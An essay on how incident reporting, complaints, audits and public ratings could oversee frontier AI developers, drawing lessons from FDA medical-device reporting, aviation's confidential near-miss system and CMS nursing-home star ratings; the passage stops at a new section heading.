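# Incident reporting, complaints and audits as ways to oversee private AI developers

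## Why private providers are hard to oversee and what reporting is meant to fix

Incident reporting, complaint procedures and outside audits are ways for governments and the public to learn how a private company's product or service fails. Regulators in the United States and Europe have applied them to makers of medical devices, nursing homes, online platforms, self-driving car companies and vendors of hiring software. More recently, legislators have extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The schemes differ greatly in detail, but they all exist because the company that runs a service usually knows far more about its failures than outsiders do.

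Every provider has exclusive access to some facts about its product and strong reasons to keep many of them confidential. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes it as inevitable for these reasons. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors uncover some of the missing information, but they cannot force a company to hand over its records, as a government can. A government can also make every company in an industry count the same thing in the same way, which is necessary for comparing their figures.

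Users, third parties and the state each lack different information about a private provider. A user sees only her own case. A patient knows how her operation went, but not how often the hospital's patients come back with infections. Third parties, who never chose the service, may know even less. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car knows it happened, but a job applicant may never learn that a program screened her out. The state knows what companies file and what its inspectors happen to find.

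Providers can also be unaware of their own errors. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states then required hospitals to disclose errors. Fung and colleagues judge those schemes ineffective, partly because most errors happen with few people present, and patients, nurses and even doctors may not notice them, which can leave a hospital with no record of an error to disclose.

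Both problems recur with AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including where developers get their data, how they test models before release and what happens afterwards. Developers don't see everything either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of a failure may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and firms that build applications on someone else's model. For example, the developer may have the conversation logs while a hospital has the evidence of injury.

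Market choice alone does not solve this problem. Customers can avoid a dangerous provider only if they can tell it from a safe one beforehand, and the provider holds the failure rates they would need. Even good information is of little use to people who have no practical alternative. In *Full Disclosure*, a study of American disclosure laws, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) found that warning labels on workplace chemicals had little impact, in part because workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use something else. Third parties are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Lack of information also makes it hard to sue. A claimant must establish attribution, meaning that this product caused this harm, but the defendant usually holds the design files, logs and earlier complaints that would settle the point. Courts can order a company to produce them,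 but generally only after somebody has suspected enough to sue.

### Five channels

Compulsory incident reporting puts the burden of disclosure on the provider. When an event meets the legal threshold for reporting, the company must send the regulator an account by a deadline, giving the dates, product, harm and suspected cause. The regulator should then investigate, warn other users, order a repair, or search the accumulated reports for a pattern that no single company could see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for these reports, including testing whether a safety measure works and pricing insurance.

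Complaints start with the person harmed or a witness, who reports to the company, a regulator or an independent body. The recipient should answer, correct the decision, pay compensation or escalate the case. Complaints matter most where a company's own monitoring misses problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But people won't complain about an automated decision if they don't know it was automated. Sidhu and colleagues also find little work on how to help people without technical knowledge file a usable report.

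In civil-society oversight, organisations outside both the company and the state, such as consumer associations, unions, patient groups and university researchers, do part of the work. The company or the regulator must give them access to data or meetings. They analyse what they get, publish it and press for action, or go to court where the law lets them. The website Scorecard, launched in 1998, is an early example. US factories already had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, but the government published the totals without indicating how dangerous the releases were. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, recounts how Bill Pease, a community organiser trained in toxicology, and two computing specialists built the site, which added information on toxicity and exposure, ranked the polluters and let visitors write to their representatives.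 It cost $1.5 million to start.

Public performance data cover every provider on a regular schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The provider or an inspector must publish figures or grades in a common format. This is meant to help users compare providers and choose better ones, so that providers that lose customers improve to win them back.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the company against a stated standard. The company must give the auditor access to its records, staff or systems. The auditor may see a great deal, but the public often gets only a verdict. The company should then fix the problems the auditor found, and a regulator or customer can act on a bad result. Audits also help check information from the other channels, since self-reported figures are only as reliable as the company reporting them. US law did not provide for systematic audits of the factories'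 chemical figures, and Fung, Graham and Weil note that reported pollution sometimes fell suddenly because a company had changed how it made its estimates.

### How published information changes behaviour

Publishing information is only the first step. Fung, Graham and Weil describe how users must then take in and understand the information and change their choices, and how the provider must notice the change and improve in response. They distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. For example, Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and other chronic illness. If shoppers go on buying biscuits by price and taste, the labels have no effect. If shoppers switch to biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have an effect but still fail. They are effective only if people end up eating in a way that lowers the risk of disease.

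Users act on information only if it is valuable to them, fits the way they already make decisions, and is something they understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades met all three conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post an A, B or C in the window, where diners see it when they are choosing where to eat. Early research found that revenue rose for restaurants with high grades and fell for those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Chemical safety data sheets did much worse; in one study, workers understood only about 60% of the content. Hospital report cards didn't fit the way patients make decisions. Most patients still rely on their doctor and family, and many have no real choice of hospital.

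Even when disclosure changes what buyers do, the company may misread why. A factory manager learns what to change from an inspector who enforces a standard, but from a fall in sales he learns only that something is wrong. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. On the other hand, companies sometimes act before any user does. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the first figures came out, so a reporting scheme may still have worked even if hardly anyone reads its data, because companies feared that someone would.

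When the chain works through the market, it excludes people who are not customers. People who live near a chemical plant but don't buy from it cannot punish it by switching to a competitor. They depend on political pressure, usually applied by an organisation that can interpret the data.

### The case for a third party

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two scholars of regulation, argued in their article *Tripartism* (1991) that such organisations should have a formal role. They start from a dilemma, which they model with game theory. A regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly can both gain if the company honours the spirit of the rules and the regulator does not punish every slip. This cooperation lasts only if each side expects further dealings and would retaliate against cheating. But the conditions that favour cooperation also favour capture, in which the regulator comes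 to serve the company's interests. In the model, a captured regulator has less incentive to retaliate when the company cheats. The standard ways to reduce capture are to rotate staff, narrow officials' discretion and give one agency several industries to watch, but these also damage cooperation.

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to empower public-interest groups as a third player, with a place in negotiations and, in some versions, the power to prosecute. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The group doesn't have to attend every meeting. One of them had worked with an Australian consumer federation that could staff only about 50 standard-setting committees at a time. The federation sometimes declined a seat and asked for the drafts and minutes instead. The standards body kept it informed because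 it expected trouble if the federation later found out about something it hadn't been told.

The paper called its case purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* replied that the paper had underrated the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that its proposals were unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection has some merit. Fung and colleagues observe that an environmental group may exaggerate a threat to gain members. Somebody also has to decide which groups take part. But the objection is a stronger argument against giving such groups a say over outcomes than against letting them see the evidence, because a self-interested group can still spot an accident that a company left out.

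### From an event to a report

Regulators often have little more to go on than a count of reports. Several things have to happen before an event enters that count, and each of them loses some:

reports = incidents × share detected × share recognised as reportable × share actually reported

Suppose a product causes 1,000 incidents in a year. The company detects half of them, or 500. Its staff recognise 40% of those as events the law covers, which leaves 200. They file reports on half of these, and the regulator receives 100:

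1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100

Suppose the company then makes its product safer, so that incidents fall to 500, and also installs better monitoring, trains its staff and stops withholding bad news. If it detects 90% of incidents, recognises 80% of those it detects and reports 90% of those it recognises, the regulator receives 500 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 324 reports. The number of reports has more than tripled even though the number of incidents has halved. A newspaper that ranked companies by number of reports would put this one near the bottom, and the company's managers might conclude that reporting openly had been a mistake.

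A regulator cannot work out how many incidents occurred from the number of reports alone. A hundred reports could come from 125 incidents at a company where 80% are reported, or from 10,000 at one where 1% are. To narrow the range, the regulator needs evidence from outside the reporting system, such as complaints, hospital records or an audit of the company's logs.

All three losses are well documented. The hospital errors that nobody noticed were a failure of detection. Recognition is hard because telling a medical error from a bad outcome that no one could have prevented can take a long investigation. Congress's investigators suggested that more than a third of the factories covered by the toxic-release programme filed nothing in its early years.

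### What counts as an incident

The first term in the formula depends on a definition that people who work on AI have not agreed on. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI failures, and its editors use a broad definition that covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged, since the editors do not rule on every factual claim. A "near harm" event, or near miss, is one that could have caused harm but did not.

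The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident more narrowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition requires that the incident lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls dangers that have not yet caused such harm "hazards". Legislators have mostly used severity as a threshold too, as in the "serious incident" of the EU AI Act and the "critical safety incident" of US state laws on frontier AI.

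If a self-driving car braked late and stopped inches from a cyclist, the database's editors would record an incident, but the OECD's definition would exclude it. Neither counts it as an incident when researchers show that marks on a stop sign can fool a car's software. The database files that as an ["[S11|issue"]], meaning a harm that has yet to occur.

There is a good argument for the broad definition, which includes near misses, because people can learn the same lessons from them as from accidents without anyone being harmed. Older high-risk industries collect near-miss reports systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The drawback is that companies have more reports to write and officials have more to read.

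Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a fault that recurs in a thousand conversations is one incident or a thousand. The database's staff titled a May 2026 talk *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, but they use "report" to mean a source document, and several reports may describe the same incident.

Even an accurate count of incidents leaves two further problems. First, it can be hard to tell what caused a harm. There may be several causes, as when a person already in crisis has been talking to a chatbot, and a fault may lie in the model, in the application built on it or in how somebody used it. Second, turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, the total amount of use. Ten crashes in a million miles is a worse record than ten crashes in ten million. The AI Incident Database presents aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since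 1970, as an example to follow. For an AI service, the denominator might be conversations or users, and the company holds that number too.

Any scheme therefore has to answer four questions. Does the company, the victim or an outsider learn of the failure first? What triggers a duty to report, and does it cover near misses or only harm? Who can check what the company said, and with what access to its records? What happens as a result? On the last question, Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* warns that companies are unlikely to take much notice of a maximum penalty that a regulator lacks the political strength to impose. They may pay more attention to whether the regulator has a range of smaller sanctions, including some it can use without going to court.

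## Incident reports on medical devices, compared with aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, from blood-sugar meters to heart implants, and requires their makers to report failures. It receives over two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Proposals for AI often borrow from this scheme. Bommasani and colleagues use the medical term "adverse event reporting" for the system they recommend to California. AI proposals also often draw on aviation, which collects reports quite differently.

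### What device makers must report

The federal regulation in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report when it receives information that "reasonably suggests" a device it sells may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The information can come from any source. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

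This reporting threshold is low because the company must report even if it is not sure that its device was to blame. It also covers near misses. If an infusion pump stops, but a nurse happens to be watching and restarts it before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer must still report the fault once it learns of it.

Importers and health facilities have duties too, which the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

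| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
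| Importer | Dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Patients and individual clinicians can report to the FDA voluntarily. A near miss on a ward therefore reaches the agency only if somebody chooses to report it or complains to the manufacturer.

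A device manufacturer's reporting process starts with its complaint file. Any message alleging that a device is faulty, even a phone call, counts as a complaint, and staff must assess whether it describes a reportable event. The company must then investigate the cause. If the hospital left out details, the company must try to get them, and if it fails it must explain what it tried. Anything it learns later goes into a supplementary report. So the FDA mostly learns about a failure from the company that both made the device and investigated what went wrong.

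The public can read the reports in a database called MAUDE. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, it holds the last ten years of reports and is updated monthly.

### Late, undated and hidden reports

In March 2025 *The BMJ* published a cross-sectional study of how well manufacturers meet the 30-day deadline. For each report that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022, the researchers compared the date the company said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's summary, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the sample contained 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. About 65% concerned malfunctions, 35% injuries and 0.3% deaths.

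Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time. Another 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the company knew of the event, and 9.1% arrived later than that. The remaining 15.5% had a missing or invalid date. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but this figure combines about 600,000 reports that were demonstrably late with some 685,000 that had no valid date. Because nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the undated reports were on time, the true share of late reports could be anywhere from 13.5% to 29%, assuming companies reported the other dates honestly.

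The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. The researchers took this as a sign that most companies can meet the deadline, and they urged the FDA to send warning letters, follow them with enforcement and perhaps publish a list of the worst offenders. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, offered another explanation to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. After an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed two million service records dating from 2018 and reported what it found. By BD's account, these reports were late because it had failed to recognise events in its own files as reportable, not because it had held back customers' complaints. That failure is the middle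 loss in the reporting formula given earlier, and correcting it added to BD's count of late reports.

That may be fair to BD, but it doesn't excuse every manufacturer. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because their sound-damping foam was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Reporting has not obviously improved since. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, covered a new study whose researchers put the undercount at 12,000 adverse events or more and said the FDA had allowed some companies to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. Twelve thousand is a small number compared with two million reports a year, but it is a minimum.

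For two decades the FDA itself kept a large share of reports out of public view. Its "alternative summary reporting" programme let selected manufacturers send periodic summaries of problems the agency considered well understood, instead of a separate report on each event. This was sensible, because officials learn little from repeated reports of a known fault. But the summaries did not go into the public database, MAUDE, so surgeons and patients who searched it could not tell how much was missing. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that MAUDE held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the hidden database.

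The FDA closed the programme within months of her article. It also released millions of reports from 1999 to 2019, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. A newer programme, which began in August 2018, still lets some manufacturers summarise malfunctions every quarter. Those summaries do appear in MAUDE, but one entry can represent many malfunctions, so a count of entries can understate the number of malfunctions.

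The stapler case is a warning for anyone designing an incident reporting scheme for AI. The companies had complied and the regulator had the data, but the people choosing which stapler to use could not see it, so the information asymmetry remained.

### Devices that use AI

*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports on all devices from 2015 to 2019, of which only 215 were under the product codes for software that is a medical device in its own right. Faults in the software inside a pump or scanner fall under other codes. Reports about AI are even harder to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes researchers sifting reports by hand because the standard names for devices include no codes for AI.

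Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough search, reported in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They matched a list of FDA-cleared AI devices against MAUDE, the FDA's database of device incident reports, and ended up with 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. That averages little more than one report per device over as many as 14 years.

Most of the reports concerned two products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes from patients' samples had 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and a blood-sugar meter that works with a phone app had 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This doesn't match their table, in which the four largest product categories add up to 776 reports, or 82%, so the difference from devices without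 AI may not be real.

These counts don't show that the two products are dangerous. Babic and colleagues note that the products' makers may report more diligently, and MAUDE doesn't record how many devices are in use. Some of the meter's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A platform for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

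Many of the reports also lacked the information needed to investigate them. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which matters especially because an AI tool may do well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. The date was missing from 298, and 610 did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional. Reports on other devices have the same gaps, but less often. The date is missing from 22% of them, compared with 32% of reports on AI devices.

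Companies classify each report as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and these labels are misleading too. Both death reports in the sample were about the blood-sugar meter, but neither recorded any sign that the meter was involved in the death. One injury report concerned a patient whose heart analysis came back negative and who later had serious chest pain. The company, HeartFlow, traced the wrong result to a human analyst, not to its software. In these cases the companies over-reported. Babic and colleagues would like an independent investigator to examine deaths and serious injuries before a report is filed.

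The deeper problem, which better-completed forms would not solve, is that the scheme developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a broken part is usually easy to recognise. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports using an international list of 27 main categories of device problem, only one of which covers software, including AI.

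A program can make a wrong prediction without malfunctioning. If an accurate program gives patients an 80% chance of having a disease, about one in five of them will turn out not to have it. Suppose instead that only 30 of 100 patients given that score by another program are ill. That program is badly wrong, but each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, looks just like one of the 20 or so false alarms that an accurate program would have produced. A doctor who sees one or two of them has nothing to report, because the fault can be found only by comparing many predictions with what actually happened.

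Other failures of AI devices are similar. A program trained on patients in New York may do worse in California, where different chronic illnesses are common. It may work well overall but poorly for one ethnic group, or the patients may change over the years while the program stays the same. If doctors find a tool useless, they will probably ignore it, which generates no report either. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in training data or in the conditions of use, and check how the device performs for different groups. They also consider labels that state which patients the developer tested the product on. Under the first proposal, manufacturers would report on performance instead of individual events, which seems right for this kind of fault.

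In 2026 the FDA began changing how it publishes these reports, but faster publication will not supply the locations that some of them lack. In March it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. It promised to publish reports in real time and to move device reports to the platform by the end of May. According to the law firm note Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system was expected to offer device reports going back to 1986 and tools to sort and chart them. The move may have been delayed, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using the old device database, MAUDE, in August.

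The FDA is still consulting on AI itself. In August it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it asked, among other things, how to monitor them once they are on sale (FDA, 2026). Patients, health providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency has also made AI one of its priorities for guidance in fiscal year 2027, as reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

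### How aviation learns of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA had NASA, the space agency, run the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA also does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots.

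Anyone involved in flying can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts with long aviation experience read it and may telephone the reporter for more detail. They then remove the names and return the slip that identified the reporter, as proof of filing. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Anonymised reports go into a public database.

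The FAA protects people who report incidents in two ways. Its rules bar it from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will also waive the fine or suspension for someone who filed a report within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

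The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, nearly all about near misses, because accidents are reported elsewhere. These reports can't be used to calculate the rate of near misses, even though the number of flights is well known, because reporting is voluntary and pilots who suspect they have broken a rule have an extra reason to file. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights gives only the rate of reporting. NASA uses the system to find hazards, and one good report can be enough to identify a hazard.

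Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, and must preserve the wreckage and recorders. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and often criticises it. It lets the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts, since they know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. It can only make recommendations, not impose fines or change rules. US law also prevents claimants from using its reports on probable cause in a suit for damages, so companies have less to lose by cooperating.

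Accident rates in aviation come from accident counts, which are close to complete because an airliner crash is hard to conceal. Many of the early warnings come from a separate system, the ASRS. The FDA tries to get both rates and early warnings from a single database of reports from manufacturers.

### Should AI developers copy aviation?

Writers on AI policy often credit the ASRS with making flying safer. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), for example, who want a database of AI incidents in financial markets, write in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the ASRS contributed to a 95% fall in deaths in commercial aviation over two decades. It may well have contributed, but the figure doesn't measure how much. The ASRS was already over 25 years old when that period began, and during the same decades airlines also adopted better warnings of terrain and of other aircraft, more reliable engines and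 better simulators. Gupta and colleagues also describe reporters as free from the fear of discipline except for gross negligence, but the FAA promises considerably less protection than that.

The better argument for copying aviation is that its institutions address problems the device scheme plainly has. A device maker investigates its own product and decides how to describe the result, whereas an independent board writes the official account of an airline crash. An engineer at a device company who notices a fault must rely on her employer to report it, but a co-pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. AI could have similar arrangements to aviation's. An independent board with a legal right to the developer's logs could investigate the worst incidents, and staff at AI companies could report near misses in confidence to a body that has no power to punish them.

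The confidential channel would need some redesign for AI, though. Pilots use the ASRS partly because the FAA, which can take away their licences, can waive penalties for those who report. AI engineers have no licence to lose. They risk being fired, or sued by their employer over trade secrets, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would prevent neither, so they would need protection against the company. Offering the waiver to the company instead would be riskier, because a developer could gain immunity for a known danger just by reporting it.

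Aviation also has the advantage that trained people witness most of its failures. A few dozen airlines carry nearly all US passengers, and their crews know what a normal landing approach looks like. Frontier AI developers are also few, but their models run inside thousands of other companies' products, where the only person who sees a bad answer may be a user who believes it.

Pilots and airlines also share a stake in safety. Pilots are on board the aircraft, and a crash at one airline frightens the customers of all the others, so even rivals gain by exchanging warnings. An AI developer's staff seldom suffer from its model's mistakes. A scandal at one AI company may hurt the whole industry, but it may also send customers to a competitor.

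Even in aviation, the shared stake in safety can fail to prevent accidents. Boeing left new flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals for its 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, several US pilots complained about the aircraft or its manual through the ASRS, but the FAA did not ground the MAX until after the second crash. A confidential channel can reveal a problem, but someone with power over the manufacturer still has to act on it.

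The hardest difference to design around is that some AI failures go unnoticed. When an aircraft crashes, everyone knows, and investigators can usually establish which aircraft it was, when it crashed and what the crew did. Some AI failures are similarly visible, including most crashes of self-driving cars and a break-in by an AI agent that leaves traces on a victim's computers. For such cases, Gupta and colleagues suggest an equivalent of the flight recorder, which would preserve the system's decision logic, unusual inputs and any human override. But a recorder helps only after someone has noticed a failure, and no one would have known to check it for the program that gave 100 patients the same 80% score.

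Aviation also has a method for finding problems that nobody reports, though advocates of copying aviation mention this method less often. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the crew's errors, including those the crew doesn't notice. Because the observers know how many flights they watched, they can calculate an error rate. An editorial that accompanied the *BMJ* study proposed similar active monitoring of medical devices, based on routine care records, with MAUDE as a supplement. For AI, an outside body could regularly examine a sample of ordinary uses and check the results against what happened afterwards. This would cost more than a reporting form and raise serious privacy questions, but it could detect a program that is wrong too often but never visibly breaks.

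## Public ratings of nursing homes and of AI developers

The United States has about 15,000 nursing homes. Most are private businesses, but they get most of their income from two public programmes, Medicaid and Medicare. Medicaid insures people on low incomes and pays for most long-term residents. Medicare mainly insures people over 65 and pays for short stays after hospital treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs both programmes, can therefore demand data from almost every home as a condition of payment. It publishes ratings based on those data so that families can compare homes before anything has gone wrong.

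Families often have only a few days to find a place for a relative who is leaving hospital, and a resident with dementia may be unable to tell them how the staff treat her. From 2002 CMS put a lot of information about each home online, but people found it hard to understand, and at first it had little effect on which homes they chose. In December 2008 the agency condensed it into a rating of one to five stars. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* still advises families to visit homes, and warns that a home close to relatives may be better than a higher-rated one far away, because visits can improve care.

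### How CMS calculates the stars

| Part of the rating | What it covers | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Breaches of federal standards | State inspectors' visits and complaint investigations |
| Staffing | Nursing hours per resident, weekend staffing, staff turnover | Payroll records that the home submits |
| Quality measures | 15 measures, such as falls, pressure ulcers and hospital stays | Ten from the home's own assessments of residents, five from Medicare claims |

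State inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and spend several days in the home. CMS assigns points to each breach they find, based on how serious and widespread it is. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) assigns 4 points to an isolated breach that could do more than minimal harm, and up to 175 to a widespread one that puts residents in immediate jeopardy. The agency used to count the last three inspections, but inspectors fell so far behind during the pandemic that some of these were over 45 months old. According to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), only the last two now count, with three-quarters of the weight on the latest inspection and the past year's complaint investigations.

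CMS then grades the homes in each state on a curve. The best 10% get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the agency divides the rest equally among two, three and four. The curve allows for differences between states, such as stricter inspectors, but makes stars hard to compare across state lines. Under the August 2026 cut-offs in CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 30 points would get five stars in California and two in Kentucky. The share of five-star homes in a state also stays about the same even if every home improves. CMS uses national thresholds instead for the quality measures. It raises them every six months by half the previous improvement, as LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, explained in July 2026.

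The overall rating starts from the inspection stars. A home gains a star if it has a five-star staffing rating and loses a star if it has a one-star staffing rating, and the quality measures work the same way. A home with three inspection stars can therefore reach five overall through its staffing and quality ratings, which both depend heavily on data that the home supplies.

The quality measures are the weakest part of the ratings because a home's own employees record the data, and their employer may lose points for the problems they record. The employees assess each resident on arrival, every 90 days and on departure, and note whether the resident has fallen, has pressure ulcers or takes antipsychotic drugs. CMS turns their answers into percentages.

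### Checking the homes' figures

Until 2018 the homes also reported their own staffing levels, on a form that covered a short period around the annual inspection and that officials rarely audited. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required CMS to collect daily payroll records instead. The agency began collecting them in 2016 and based the staffing stars on them from April 2018. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* analysed the new records and found that most homes had fewer nurses and care workers than they had told the government. On the worst-staffed days at an average home, each person on duty looked after nearly twice as many residents as on the best-staffed days.

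Geng and Stevenson (2019), with David Grabowski of Harvard, examined the payroll records of 15,399 homes from April 2017 to March 2018 in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*. Seventy percent of the homes had reported more care staff on the old form than their payroll showed, and the gap was widest at for-profit homes, according to McKnight’s in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. More than half of all homes met CMS's expected staffing level, which accounted for how ill their residents were, on less than a fifth of days.

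Staffing rose sharply in the two weeks around an inspection, so a home could have filled in the old form truthfully and still misled families about staffing during the rest of the year. The 70% figure therefore does not mean that 70% of homes lied. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski said that both this temporary rise and the switch from self-reports to payroll data probably explained the gap.

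Trade groups objected that payroll data can understate staffing, because the system deducts a 30-minute meal break and may leave out the hours that salaried staff work beyond 40 a week. The researchers conceded the point about salaried staff, but noted that four in five nursing-home employees are paid by the hour. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the federal health department, has pointed out that the payroll data still come from the homes. However, false entries are now riskier, because CMS audits the submissions and gives a home with significant discrepancies one star for staffing for three months. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, a 2026 paper, finds that the turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers.

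In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the HHS inspector general ran a similar check on falls. Investigators searched Medicare's hospital claims for patients admitted after a fall with a fracture, a dislocated joint or a serious head injury. They then checked whether the nursing home had recorded the fall in the assessment it must file when a resident goes into hospital. In the year to June 2023, they found 42,236 such falls, of which the homes had failed to report 18,369, or 43%.

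Homes with published fall rates of 2% or less had left out almost two-thirds of the falls the investigators found, compared with about a third at homes with rates of 5% or more. Some of this difference is automatic, since leaving out falls lowers a home's rate. But a family who chose a home for its low fall rate might well have chosen one that underreported its falls. One large non-profit home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three. It had a five-star rating and a published fall rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

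The 43% figure probably overstates the error in the star ratings. The ratings use the fall rate among long-stay residents, and homes failed to report 27% of those residents' falls, compared with 54% for people who stayed 100 days or less. The investigators also did not establish why falls went unreported. A home may not have known how badly a resident was hurt when it filled in the form, although it is supposed to correct the form once it finds out. But for-profit homes failed to report 45% of falls and government-owned homes 33%, and the rate ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. Differences that large suggest that many homes could report better if they had to.

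CMS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and is working on a measure of falls that also uses hospital claims, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendations as unimplemented. CMS has moved faster on antipsychotic drugs, which homes can use to sedate residents who don't need them. The antipsychotic measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, and some homes had recorded that diagnosis too freely. CMS therefore decided to start checking diagnoses and prescriptions against insurance claims in January 2026. With the claims data, the measured national share of long-stay residents on these drugs rises from 14.64% to 16.98%.

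### How report cards changed which patients surgeons treated

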